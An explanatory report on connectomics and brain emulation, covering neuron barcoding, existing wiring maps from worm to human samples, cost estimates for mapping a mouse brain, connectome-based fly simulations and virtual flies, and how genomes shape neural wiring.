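Barcoding neurons could make them easier to trace. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, presents PRISM, a method from the non-profit E11 Bio that uses genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 small protein tags. Researchers expand the tissue, stain for the tags, and read the combination as a colour code. If a torn section interrupts an axon, the code can show which nearby fragment on the other side belongs to it.

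Eighteen tags give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible codes. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so on average more than 250 neurons would share each code. Most neurons that share a code are far apart, so software can still distinguish them by position. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 tags, only about 10 million of a human brain's 80 billion neurons would share a code with a neuron they connect to.

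Getting the tags into the cells is a bigger problem. One of the better viruses for delivering genes through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. The tags also have to spread evenly through each neuron, because tracing is hardest at the end of the axon, where a faint code may be unreadable. E11 Bio's pilot study mapped only part of a mouse hippocampus, far less than a whole brain.

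X-rays are a third option. They pass through several millimetres of tissue and have come close to 30-nanometre resolution, but the imaging requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator whose beamlines are heavily booked. The main project to image a human brain with X-rays aims for 300-nanometre resolution, which is too coarse to show individual synapses.

### The maps so far

| Tissue | Neurons and synapses | State of the map |
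|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm, whole nervous system | About 300 neurons, 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions | Complete, with about ten datasets from individual worms |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | About 3,000 neurons and 550,000 synapses | Complete |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | About 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses | Complete and proofread |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | About 167,000 neurons | Complete and proofread |
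| Zebrafish larva, brain | Roughly 100,000 neurons | Imaged several times, with proofreading under way in 2025 |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 1,700 neurons proofread |
| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | About 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses | 104 neurons proofread at release |

The first map of a worm's wiring appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work. The team tried a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory but found it inadequate, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. Their map combined sections from several worms. Later researchers mapped individual worms, including both sexes and five stages of development, and found that some synapses differ even between genetically identical animals.

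The fly is the largest animal with a finished map. A team published a map of half of one female's central brain in 2020, and a map of another female's whole brain followed in 2024. In UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, the researchers said they planned to map a male next because some neurons differ between the sexes. The male map came out in 2025 and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) also lists the larva of a marine worm, *Platynereis dumerilii*, among the completed connectomes.

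Researchers could compare more than one fly to check how well a single map represents the species. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* reports that the wiring is highly consistent from one fly to another, apart from developmental wiring defects in about 0.5 per cent of neurons. This consistency is encouraging for a species-generic emulation of a fly. Mammals may vary more because experience changes their wiring, but no one has two whole mammalian connectomes to compare.

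The zebrafish could become the first vertebrate with a complete map of its brain's wiring. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larva during behavioural tasks and then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Schons says that this paired dataset has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

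The largest densely traced sample of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole, published by the MICrONS consortium in 2025. The dataset includes activity recordings from the same tissue. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

The human sample, H01, came from a patient's epilepsy surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at 0.00007 per cent of the brain in their text but 0.000001 per cent in a table. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so one cubic millimetre is about 0.00008 per cent of the whole. The figure in the text is right, allowing for rounding and differences in brain size, and the one in the table is about 80 times too low. The sample produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each reconstructed neuron.

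### What would a mouse brain cost?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map, in 2025 dollars, to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, mapping all the neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion. But mouse neurons are harder to map than fish neurons, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. He calculates that mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a total cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

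The most cited estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain comes from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British research charity. As Schons summarises it, running twenty electron microscopes for about five years would cost $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The project could take up to 17 years. Payne's breakdown of the same estimate adds about $400 million a year for two years to align and trace the images.

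Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take roughly 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is just under three hours for each of the 70 million neurons, far less than the 40 hours for a large cortical neuron. The estimate therefore depends on most neurons being much quicker to proofread. That is plausible, because a great many are small cells in the cerebellum with few branches, but no one has proofread enough of a mouse brain to be sure of the average.

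Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million. Later in the same essay he gives a higher cost, in the "low hundreds of millions" for the first mouse and tens of millions for each later one. Both figures are far below Wellcome's and depend on several things going right.

Most importantly, machines would have to take over nearly all the proofreading. PATHFINDER's best result would not be enough to reach the lower figure of $100 million. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading costs by 84 still gives $83 million to $250 million, which would use up most or all of that budget and leave little or nothing for imaging. Barcodes or better software would have to remove much of the remaining proofreading.

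Imaging also has to become cheaper. Payne expects light microscopy of expanded tissue to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. For now, the light microscopes that can trace neurons are slow, and those that can cover a whole mouse brain are too coarse to trace them.

Cheap mapping also depends on limiting storage. Payne says that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so a cheap project would have to process and compress them as they arrived and discard most of the originals. If the software made a mistake, nobody could go back to the full images to correct it.

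Researchers have tested each of these advances, but only separately and on small samples. PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain came from electron microscope images, while Schons's plan relies mainly on light microscopes. Payne's five-year forecast, made in December 2024, assumes that E11 Bio can increase both the volume it images and the number of distinguishable barcodes about tenfold every year. So $100 million is better read as a target than an estimate. Hundreds of millions seems defensible if automated proofreading works as well across the whole brain as it did in the cortex sample, but if it doesn't, the cost goes back into the billions.

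Funders have started paying for the steps in between. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024) describes a grant to obtain the first complete vertebrate connectomes and then move on to the mouse.

### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the 91-beam microscopes, each averaging 200 million voxels per second, would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. That is 80 microscope-years, so a human brain would take about 192,000. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a separate estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, which is consistent with a somewhat slower scanning speed. At its demonstrated speed, LICONN would need nearly 900,000 microscope-years, though on much cheaper microscopes.

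At 10-nanometre resolution and two bytes per voxel, the raw images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). One estimate put the world's digital storage capacity at about 16 zettabytes in 2025, so a single brain would fill at least an eighth of it. Compression can shrink such images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the total to around 16 to 22 exabytes. Moving the data would be easier than storing it, because a scan lasting one year would produce about 600 terabits per second before compression, less than the raw output of the detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

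Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost roughly $100 billion and later ones tens of billions, based on multiplying his mouse figures by about 1,000. The estimate assumes that automated proofreading works and that microscopes and storage stay at current prices. Mass production could lower the cost considerably, but it would rise if the tissue had to be stained many times for different molecules.

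Every method that can map synapses requires a dead brain. Electron microscopy involves cutting the tissue into very thin sections or shaving away its surface, and expansion microscopy pulls the tissue apart. In living tissue, light microscopes can image only about a millimetre deep, and not finely enough to trace the thinnest axons. The best MRI scanners resolve about half a millimetre, which is thousands of times too coarse. X-rays can leave a prepared sample intact, but the dose needed for such fine detail risks damaging even fixed tissue.

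A connectome is therefore a record of one moment. Researchers cannot scan the same brain again a week later to see which synapses have changed. They also must choose which molecules to label while they still have the tissue, though no one yet knows which ones an emulation would need.

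## Does a simulated wiring diagram behave like the animal it came from?

To simulate a connectome, modellers have to add rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs, because a scan of a dead brain contains almost none of them. The fruit fly is the best animal for testing how much the missing rules matter, because its connectome is complete and biologists know what many of its neurons do.

### From map to running model

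Most fly models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which reduces a cell to a single point with one voltage. The best-known example comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, who built it from the connectome of an adult female's brain. Each of its 127,400 neurons has a voltage v and a synaptic input g:

τₘ dv/dt = (V₀ − v) + g

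τₛ dg/dt = −g

The voltage leaks back towards its resting value V₀ unless synaptic input pushes it away, and the input itself fades within a few milliseconds. If v passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and v returns to rest. After a short delay, the spike changes g in each neuron it reaches by

Δg = s × n × w

Here n is the number of synapses from the firing neuron to the receiving one, and w is the effect of a single synapse. The sign s is +1 if the firing neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them.

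| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses, n | Different for each pair of neurons | The scan |
| Sign, s | +1 or −1 | Software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images |
| Resting voltage, V₀ | −52 millivolts | Earlier fly models and recordings |
| Firing threshold | −45 millivolts | Earlier fly models and recordings |
| Membrane time constant, τₘ | 20 milliseconds | Earlier fly models and recordings |
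| Synaptic time constant, τₛ | 5 milliseconds | Earlier fly models and recordings |
| Delay before a spike takes effect | 1.8 milliseconds | Earlier fly models and recordings |
| Effect of one synapse, w | 0.275 millivolts | Chosen by the modellers |

Apart from n and s, every value is the same for all neurons, whatever their size or type. With these values, one spike through one synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so making the neuron fire takes simultaneous spikes through about 160 excitatory synapses, though spikes that arrive in quick succession also add up.

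Feeding shows how a signal travels through the model. When a living fly touches sugar with the tip of its proboscis, it extends the proboscis to eat. In the model, the experimenters make the sugar-sensing neurons fire, say, 100 times a second. Each spike adds to g in the neurons downstream. Neurons that receive enough spikes close together reach threshold and pass the signal on. Some of them connect to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, and their spikes add up until MN9 fires too. If the experimenters also activate the bitter-sensing neurons, inhibitory spikes suppress the cells that drive MN9, and MN9 fires more slowly or stops.

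### How well does the fly model predict real flies?

The modellers chose w so that sugar would make MN9 fire, so this response alone is weak evidence for the model. The model's predictions about which other neurons take part are a better test. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, 4 lifted the proboscis.

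The model got 101 of 106 predictions right, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types lifted the proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no" would have scored 87 per cent. The model found 10 of those 14 with one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall accuracy. Of all 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent excluding this screen.

Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Biologists thought that one group of taste neurons, labelled by a receptor called Ir94e, helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though too weakly to stop a fly from eating strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted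 that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this. Such a sharp difference could not have been predicted from the number of direct synapses. In the model, it comes from inhibitory neurons between the touch-sensitive neurons and the cell.

Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, which seems to signal with neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act at a distance from the synapse.

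The predicted firing rates are much less reliable than the predictions about which neurons take part. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same equations and values to a map of a second female's brain and nerve cord. When the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, MN9 fired 1.9 times a second, compared with about 93 in the original model. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, reports about 20 for the second fly, using a version of the map with more synapses. So details of how researchers prepare the data may change a rate tenfold.

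Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known roles against criteria set in advance, and seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input synapses. The escape-jump signal failed at its last step because the real connection is partly electrical, through gap junctions that the connectome omits. It worked once the team added a substitute by hand. Some of the passes are doubtful. Two steering pathways passed because they sent more activity to the legs on the correct side, but in a simulated body this turned the fly the wrong way.

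Another approach is to fit the missing values instead of making them the same for every cell. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models 64 cell types in the fly's motion-vision pathway. The researchers fixed the wiring and trained 734 unknown parameters, such as time constants, until the network could detect motion in video. The model cells' responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, even though the researchers had not fitted the model to recordings of neurons. This approach works when researchers know what a circuit is for, so it would be harder to apply to a whole brain, which has no single task.

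### The worm's missing signals

The worm *C. elegans* should be easier to simulate because its nervous system is much smaller. OpenWorm, an open-source project begun in 2011, set out to simulate the entire animal, muscles included, and the fluid around it. It has produced useful models of the parts, but in 2026 Minnick and colleagues still described the whole-animal simulation as unfinished.

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, joined a detailed nervous system to a soft body in simulated fluid. The virtual worm zigzagged towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. However, it contained only 136 of a real worm's 302 neurons, or 45 per cent, well short of the 90 per cent that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a "whole brain" model. Its makers also adjusted the synapse strengths until the activity resembled recordings.

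Randi and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel through the worm. They activated neurons in the head one at a time with light, recorded how the others responded, and built an atlas covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The measurements differed from predictions based on the anatomy. Some neurons affected others they had no direct connection to, and experiments with mutant worms showed that neuropeptides released outside the synapses were part of the reason.

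This is a serious problem for any model built only from wiring, because a better scan of the same connections would not reveal these signals. It may be less severe in the fly, whose neurons rely more on spikes, but nobody has made an equivalent atlas of a fly. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the connectome to choose which neurons to stimulate, in order to make such an atlas, an "effectome" that maps how strongly each neuron influences the others.

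### Flies in virtual bodies

In March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, cleaned itself and ate. ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix* (2026) quotes his claim that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The company hopes to emulate a mouse next and eventually a human. Human Progress reposted a version of the announcement that puts the underlying brain model's accuracy at 95 per cent. That figure matches the result of the proboscis screen, but the model's accuracy across all tested predictions was 91 per cent.

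Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It explains that the team, which includes Philip Shiu, connected his brain model to an existing simulated body called NeuroMechFly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few neurons that normally carry commands from the brain to the body. Two control turning, for example, and another sets walking speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then determine the leg movements.

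So the connectome influences when the fly turns or stops, but it doesn't coordinate the steps. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron's activity affects the movement. It calls the fly's vision "decorative", because what the fly sees has little effect on what it does, and it acknowledges that plasticity, learning and hunger are largely missing. On the criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues, this is a simulation and not yet an emulation. (Shiu is also an author of their report.)

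More virtual flies followed in September 2026, after the release of a male fly's connectome. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes a programmer who fed frames from the video game Doom into the model's sensory neurons and used the model's activity to press the controls. Another programmer connected it to Super Mario 64, where Mario jumped and ran into walls.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the source code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations do not show a full loop, in which the senses drive the brain, the brain moves the body, and the movement changes what the senses detect. The maker of a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had overtrained on one song and made little use of the visual input. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome,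 or trained the connectome's own connections. That training could account for the behaviour even if the original wiring contributed little.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how much added training can achieve by putting a worm's nervous system in control of a fly's body. Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors on the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and a trained network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. Although worms have no legs, the combined model walked like a real fly.

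Brunton and colleagues conclude that realistic behaviour is not evidence of a realistic brain. They also argue that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but a reviewer pointed out that they did not test this. Another reviewer suggested that the worm's wiring might have helped, because its circuits produce rhythms, which walking requires. The main conclusion holds despite both objections, because a model with the wrong animal's brain still produced the right behaviour. Realistic movement doesn't require a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that learned to walk and fly using an ordinary artificial network trained on recordings of real flies.

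### Which behaviours depend on the real wiring?

The best way to check whether the exact wiring produces the behavior is to compare the real network with rewired copies. These keep general features, such as how many connections each neuron has, but change which neurons connect to each other. If a rewired copy behaves the same way, the exact wiring was not responsible for the behavior.

In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the circuits that control the legs in two male flies. In the simulations, they switched on a pair of neurons that make real flies walk and looked for rhythms in the motor neurons. Rhythms were easy to produce. For one fly, 19 of 40 rewired networks produced a stronger rhythm than the fly's actual wiring, and for the other, 8 of 30 did.

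The real networks did, however, coordinate opposing muscles better than the rewired ones. These muscles, found at each leg joint, should take turns contracting, and the researchers scored this from 1 for perfect alternation to −1 for contracting together. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired ones scored about 0.15 and 0.08. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle tend to inhibit its opponent, a pattern none of the rewired networks had. This is evidence that the wiring helps coordinate muscles, but not that it can make a fly walk, because the scores are still far below 1 and the model had no body.

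Minnick and colleagues put their network in NeuroMechFly's body without training any part of it. The virtual fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. With rewired connections, it reached 18 per cent. It reached 2 per cent when the team switched off its senses and replayed the successful fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction. They concluded that navigation needs both the measured wiring and feedback from the senses.

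Muñoz Arias rebuilt this experiment and found that the navigation came from a rule Minnick and colleagues had written by hand. The rule steers the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right. The connectome supplies a single number, the valence, which sets whether and how strongly the fly approaches the smell. Without the rule, the rebuilt fly did no better than a random walk. With the valence fixed at +1, the fly found 23.5 of 32 sources using the real network, 22.9 using a rewired one, and 24.8 using one without the brain region that normally computes the valence.

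The rebuild's intact fly found 22.8 sources, compared with 30.25 in the original, so it missed the standard for a faithful copy that Muñoz Arias had set in advance. But the original paper supports the same interpretation. Minnick and colleagues restored their damaged fly's ability to approach odours by fixing the valence, and they acknowledge that their tests do not show the connectome computing the turn. They did show that the real wiring produces a suitable valence and that a rewired network mostly doesn't.

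In his own experiments, Muñoz Arias let motor neurons drive the joints directly, using both the second female's map and the male's. Sugar made the fly extend its proboscis in every run. When he pushed a leg, the network activated muscles that resisted the push, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. But neither fly could hold itself upright or walk on six legs. In free flight, even with the wing muscles and balance organs connected, the body tipped past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 milliseconds. Stable flight required a trained controller, which the connectome could steer.

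Possible explanations are that synapse counts are poor measures of strength, that the missing gap junctions and neuromodulators matter, or that the simulated body moves differently from a real one. The two flies also responded differently to a looming object, which reliably triggered the male's take-off signal but never the female's. This may be partly because her map of the visual system is incomplete. With only one animal of each sex, nobody can tell whether such differences come from sex, individual variation or mistakes in the maps.

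### Simulations the size of a brain

Other researchers have used large computers to simulate brain tissue without a complete map of its wiring. The Blue Brain Project began in Lausanne in 2005 under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. Its best-known result, from 2015, was a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of rat cortex. Nobody had traced the wiring of that tissue, so software placed the cells and connected them using statistics from many samples. The model therefore represented typical rat cortex rather than that of any particular rat.

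Markram then helped launch the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate a whole human brain. The European Union backed it from 2013 to 2023. Hundreds of neuroscientists objected to its goals and management in an open letter in 2014. The project later shifted towards shared databases and computing tools, and it never produced the promised simulation. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* cites Blue Brain as a "failed" project and warns that adding biological detail does not guarantee understanding.

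Computers have improved a great deal since then. In 2025, researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A team using JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, has run a network of simpler neurons at the scale of the human cortex. Simulations this large let researchers study effects that small networks may not show. But neither cortex has been completely mapped, so software had to generate most of the connections from general rules.

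The computational neuroscientist Thomas Nowotny distinguishes a simulation the size of a brain from a simulation of the brain. The Fugaku and JUPITER runs are of the first kind. Neither network contains any animal's memories or skills, because neither copies any of the individual connections that stored them.

### Too few recordings

More recordings of living brains would help modellers choose the values a scan leaves out. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing the individual cells. The closest attempts recorded about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and 50 per cent of the nervous system in worms. In mice, the most recorded so far is about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain.

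Most of these recordings use calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when they are active. It typically takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, too few to separate spikes a few milliseconds apart. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but they record only a few thousand cells. Newer dyes and proteins that respond directly to voltage may combine speed with coverage. Researchers have used them to record tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish larvae, though only briefly. In most experiments the animal's head has to stay still, which prevents much of its normal behaviour.

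The chemistry is even harder to record, because sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of signalling molecules that affect neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. They propose working out how structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying that relationship to larger brains. This could work if the same kinds of cells and synapses follow similar rules across species, which no one has yet shown at the scale of a whole brain.

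### Synapses that never change

Nearly all these models keep every synapse at a fixed strength while they run, so they can react but can't form lasting memories. The programmer behind the Doom fly stimulated two dopamine neurons whenever the player took damage, as a kind of punishment. A model can't learn from such a signal unless the programmer also supplies a rule for how dopamine changes its synapses.

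Minnick and colleagues added a learning rule to their model. Real flies learn to avoid a smell when dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, the region that supplies the valence in the model. The researchers let 8,377 connections there weaken when a simulated punishment arrived. All 20 virtual flies walked to the odour before training and turned away from it afterwards.

However, the flies had not learned to connect the odour with the punishment. Punishment alone had almost the same effect, because about two-thirds of the mushroom body's main neurons were firing even when there was no odour. In real flies, only 5 to 10 per cent of these neurons respond to an odour. When the team reduced one type of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength, most of this background activity disappeared. Flies that experienced the odour and punishment together then avoided the odour, while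 those that received only the punishment still approached it.

This is encouraging, since a known learning rule worked inside a network built from a real map. But the researchers chose which synapses could change, supplied the punishment signal, and decided how to calculate the valence from the mushroom body's output. With a different calculation, which added up all the output neurons' spikes, 19 of 20 trained flies still walked to the odour.

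An emulation would need update rules for every kind of synapse that learns, and measuring these rules is slow. Researchers have to measure a synapse's strength, the activity passing through it and the chemicals present, then measure its strength again hours or days later. A single scan can't show how that strength changes. Recordings of live brains usually last minutes to hours, and Zanichelli and colleagues find that even the longest are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan.

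Small mistakes in these rules could accumulate. If a rule strengthened a synapse by 0.1 per cent too much every hour and nothing corrected the error, the synapse would be 27 per cent too strong after ten days.

### What would a convincing test look like?

Researchers have not agreed on a standard for judging an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues want to test how a model behaves in a body and how it responds when experimenters switch particular neurons on or off, as well as how well it predicts neural activity. These tests would show whether a model works like a fly but could not show that it had copied a particular fly, because untrained flies of the same species behave in much the same way.

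Researchers could test whether an emulation behaves like the animal it came from by checking for a memory, as in Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to train an animal before scanning it. With flies, they could teach half of a group to avoid one odour and the other half to avoid another, then scan all the brains and give the maps to modellers who didn't know which fly had learned what. The modellers would run each emulation and identify the odour it avoided. With ten flies, the probability of getting every one right by guessing would be 1 in 1,024.

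The modellers would have to use the same equations and the same connection to the body for every fly, and fix them before seeing the results. Otherwise, a hand-written rule or a trained controller could produce the right answers. They should also repeat the test after shuffling the strengths of the synapses thought to store the memory. If the emulations still gave the right answers, the memory must have come from something other than those strengths. The modellers could then train the emulation to prefer the odour it had been avoiding, and compare its learning speed with that of living flies that had the same history.

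Current fly models would probably fail, because they count the synapses between two neurons but ignore how strong each one is, and forming this kind of memory weakens existing synapses. A weakened synapse might look smaller in the images, or the change might be purely molecular and invisible without the right labels. The map that Minnick and colleagues used has a more basic problem. For the mushroom body neurons that store odour memories, it contains only about a fifth as many output synapses per cell as an earlier map.

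## How does a genome build a brain, and how much of the result does it specify?

A fertilised fruit fly egg takes about ten days to grow the wiring that those models copy. The egg contains a genome, proteins from the mother, and chemical packaging that makes some genes easier to reach than others, but no map of that wiring.

### From one cell to a working brain

The egg divides, and its daughter cells soon begin to differ. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short stretches of DNA and raise or lower the expression of particular genes. Some of those genes make further transcription factors, so each round of gene expression changes which genes can be expressed next. Signals from neighbouring cells also affect which genes a cell expresses, so its position influences what it becomes.

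In 1957 the biologist Conrad Waddington drew a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, each standing for a type of cell. Many genes shape the landscape together, like ropes pulling on a canvas from below. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, stress that chance also plays a part. The ground is almost flat where a valley forks, so a little molecular noise may settle which way the ball rolls.

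New neurons then migrate. In the mammalian cortex, most excitatory neurons arise near the fluid-filled centre of the brain and move outwards along the fibres of glial cells. Neurons born later usually move past those born earlier, so a neuron's time of birth helps determine which layer it settles in.

Once in place, a neuron extends an axon tipped with a growth cone, a mobile structure that pushes out thin feelers called filopodia. Molecules on the surface of other cells, or released by them, attract or repel the growth cone. In vertebrates, gradients of such molecules spread the axons from the eye across their target so that neighbours in the retina stay neighbours in the brain, forming a retinotopic map. The map is rough at first. The review *Neuronal guidance genes in health and diseases* describes how the axons overshoot their proper stopping places and put out side branches along the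 way.

Near its destination, an axon touches many cells but connects to only some of them. Matching molecules on the surfaces of two cells can hold the right partners together, and *Repulsions instruct synaptic partner matching in an olfactory circuit* adds that repulsion can prevent wrong pairings. *Axon arrival times and physical occupancy establish visual projection neuron integration* (McFarland, Jang and colleagues, 2024) links the connections of some fly neurons to when the axons arrive and how much of the dendrite they occupy.

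Developing brains also make too many cells and connections and then remove the excess. Many young neurons die, often because they get too little of a survival chemical from the cells they connect to, and the survivors withdraw some of their branches and synapses. A human cortex has more synapses in early childhood than in adulthood. The genome need not specify which cells and connections disappear, because competition among them can determine that.

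Neural activity influences that competition before the animal has seen anything. In mammals, waves of spikes sweep across the retina days before the eyes open, so neighbouring cells fire together and distant ones don't. If synapses strengthen when their two neurons fire together, the connections from neighbouring cells will reinforce each other and the stray ones will weaken. *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* borrows this mechanism for artificial networks. In flies, however, the initial wiring of the visual system does not depend on activity, according to the review *Structural aspects of plasticity in the nervous system of Drosophila*.

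Experience then adjusts the circuit for the rest of the animal's life. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, gives the example of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Rat pups have a working map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form one is innate, but the map's contents depend on where the pups go.

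### How a fly wires its eye

Hiesinger's laboratory has spent more than a decade studying the fly's visual system, which shows in detail how local rules can produce exact wiring. The eye has about 800 units, each with its own lens and eight light-sensing cells called R1 to R8. The axons of R1 to R6 stop in the lamina, the first relay behind the eye.

Because the eye is curved, the six cells R1 to R6 within one unit receive light from six different points in the world. Light from any one point reaches six cells in six neighbouring units, and the fly pools their signals. The axons that leave each unit in a single bundle must therefore separate and go to six different targets, and each target must receive one axon of each type from six different bundles. About 4,800 axons make this exchange in a crowded strip of tissue.

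A separate molecular label for every target would require hundreds of labels. In *The Developmental Rules of Neural Superposition in Drosophila*, Langen, Agi and colleagues (2015) found a simpler explanation by filming growth cones in the brains of living pupae and building a computer model from the measurements. They concluded that three rules are enough: the axons first anchor themselves in a regular grid, each then extends in a direction and at a speed that depend on its type (R1 to R6), and each stops when it meets a local signal in the target area. In *Analysis of growth cone extension in standardized coordinates highlights self-organization rules*, R3 and R4 cells with altered identities ended up at different targets, which supports the idea that cell type sets the course.

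Choosing one of 800 targets takes log₂ 800, or about 9.6 bits, so a list of targets for 4,800 axons would need about 46,000 bits. The rules need only six directions and distances, a grid and a stop signal. They would also work unchanged in an eye ten times as large, while the list would become more than ten times as long.

Hiesinger's group later tested whether the targets guide the axons at all. In *Axonal self-sorting without target guidance in Drosophila visual map formation*, Agi, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024) destroyed all the lamina neurons that the axons normally connect to. The growth cones still formed the right pattern, but it did not become stable. The group's films and simulations suggest that the filopodia of neighbouring growth cones form a moving mesh that steers the axons producing it.

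The axons also have to arrive in the right order. Kehribar, Wit and colleagues (2026), in *Selective adhesion preserves eye patterning as axonal retinotopy in the Drosophila brain*, attribute this order to a wave of growth and two kinds of adhesion. The adhesion molecule Sidekick preserves the arrangement within each bundle, and another, Flamingo, holds neighbouring bundles in place. In the group's simulation, soft bodies with these properties settle into the retinotopic map as the wave passes. The shapes of the lamina neurons also emerge, although the model doesn't encode them.

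*Self-Organization*, from MATH+, the Berlin mathematics centre where part of this work began, suggests that self-organisation may be a general principle of brain development. The fly's eye is a favourable case because it repeats one unit 800 times. Other circuits seem to depend more on molecular labels. Vertebrate retinal maps need gradients of guidance molecules, and the fly's smell circuits need attracting and repelling molecules to match neurons with their partners. A genome can evidently produce precise wiring without specifying each connection, but it needs more than three rules to build a whole brain.

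### A gigabyte against a petabyte

A human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds at most 2 bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.78 gigabytes

A wiring list for the brain would have to name the target of every synapse. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰), or about 36 bits, and there are roughly 170 trillion synapses:

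1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 36.3 = 6.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 0.77 petabytes

The list is about a million times larger than the genome, even without synapse strengths. Zador made the same calculation with rounder numbers and put the shortfall at a factor of at least a million, though his own inputs give about 600,000.

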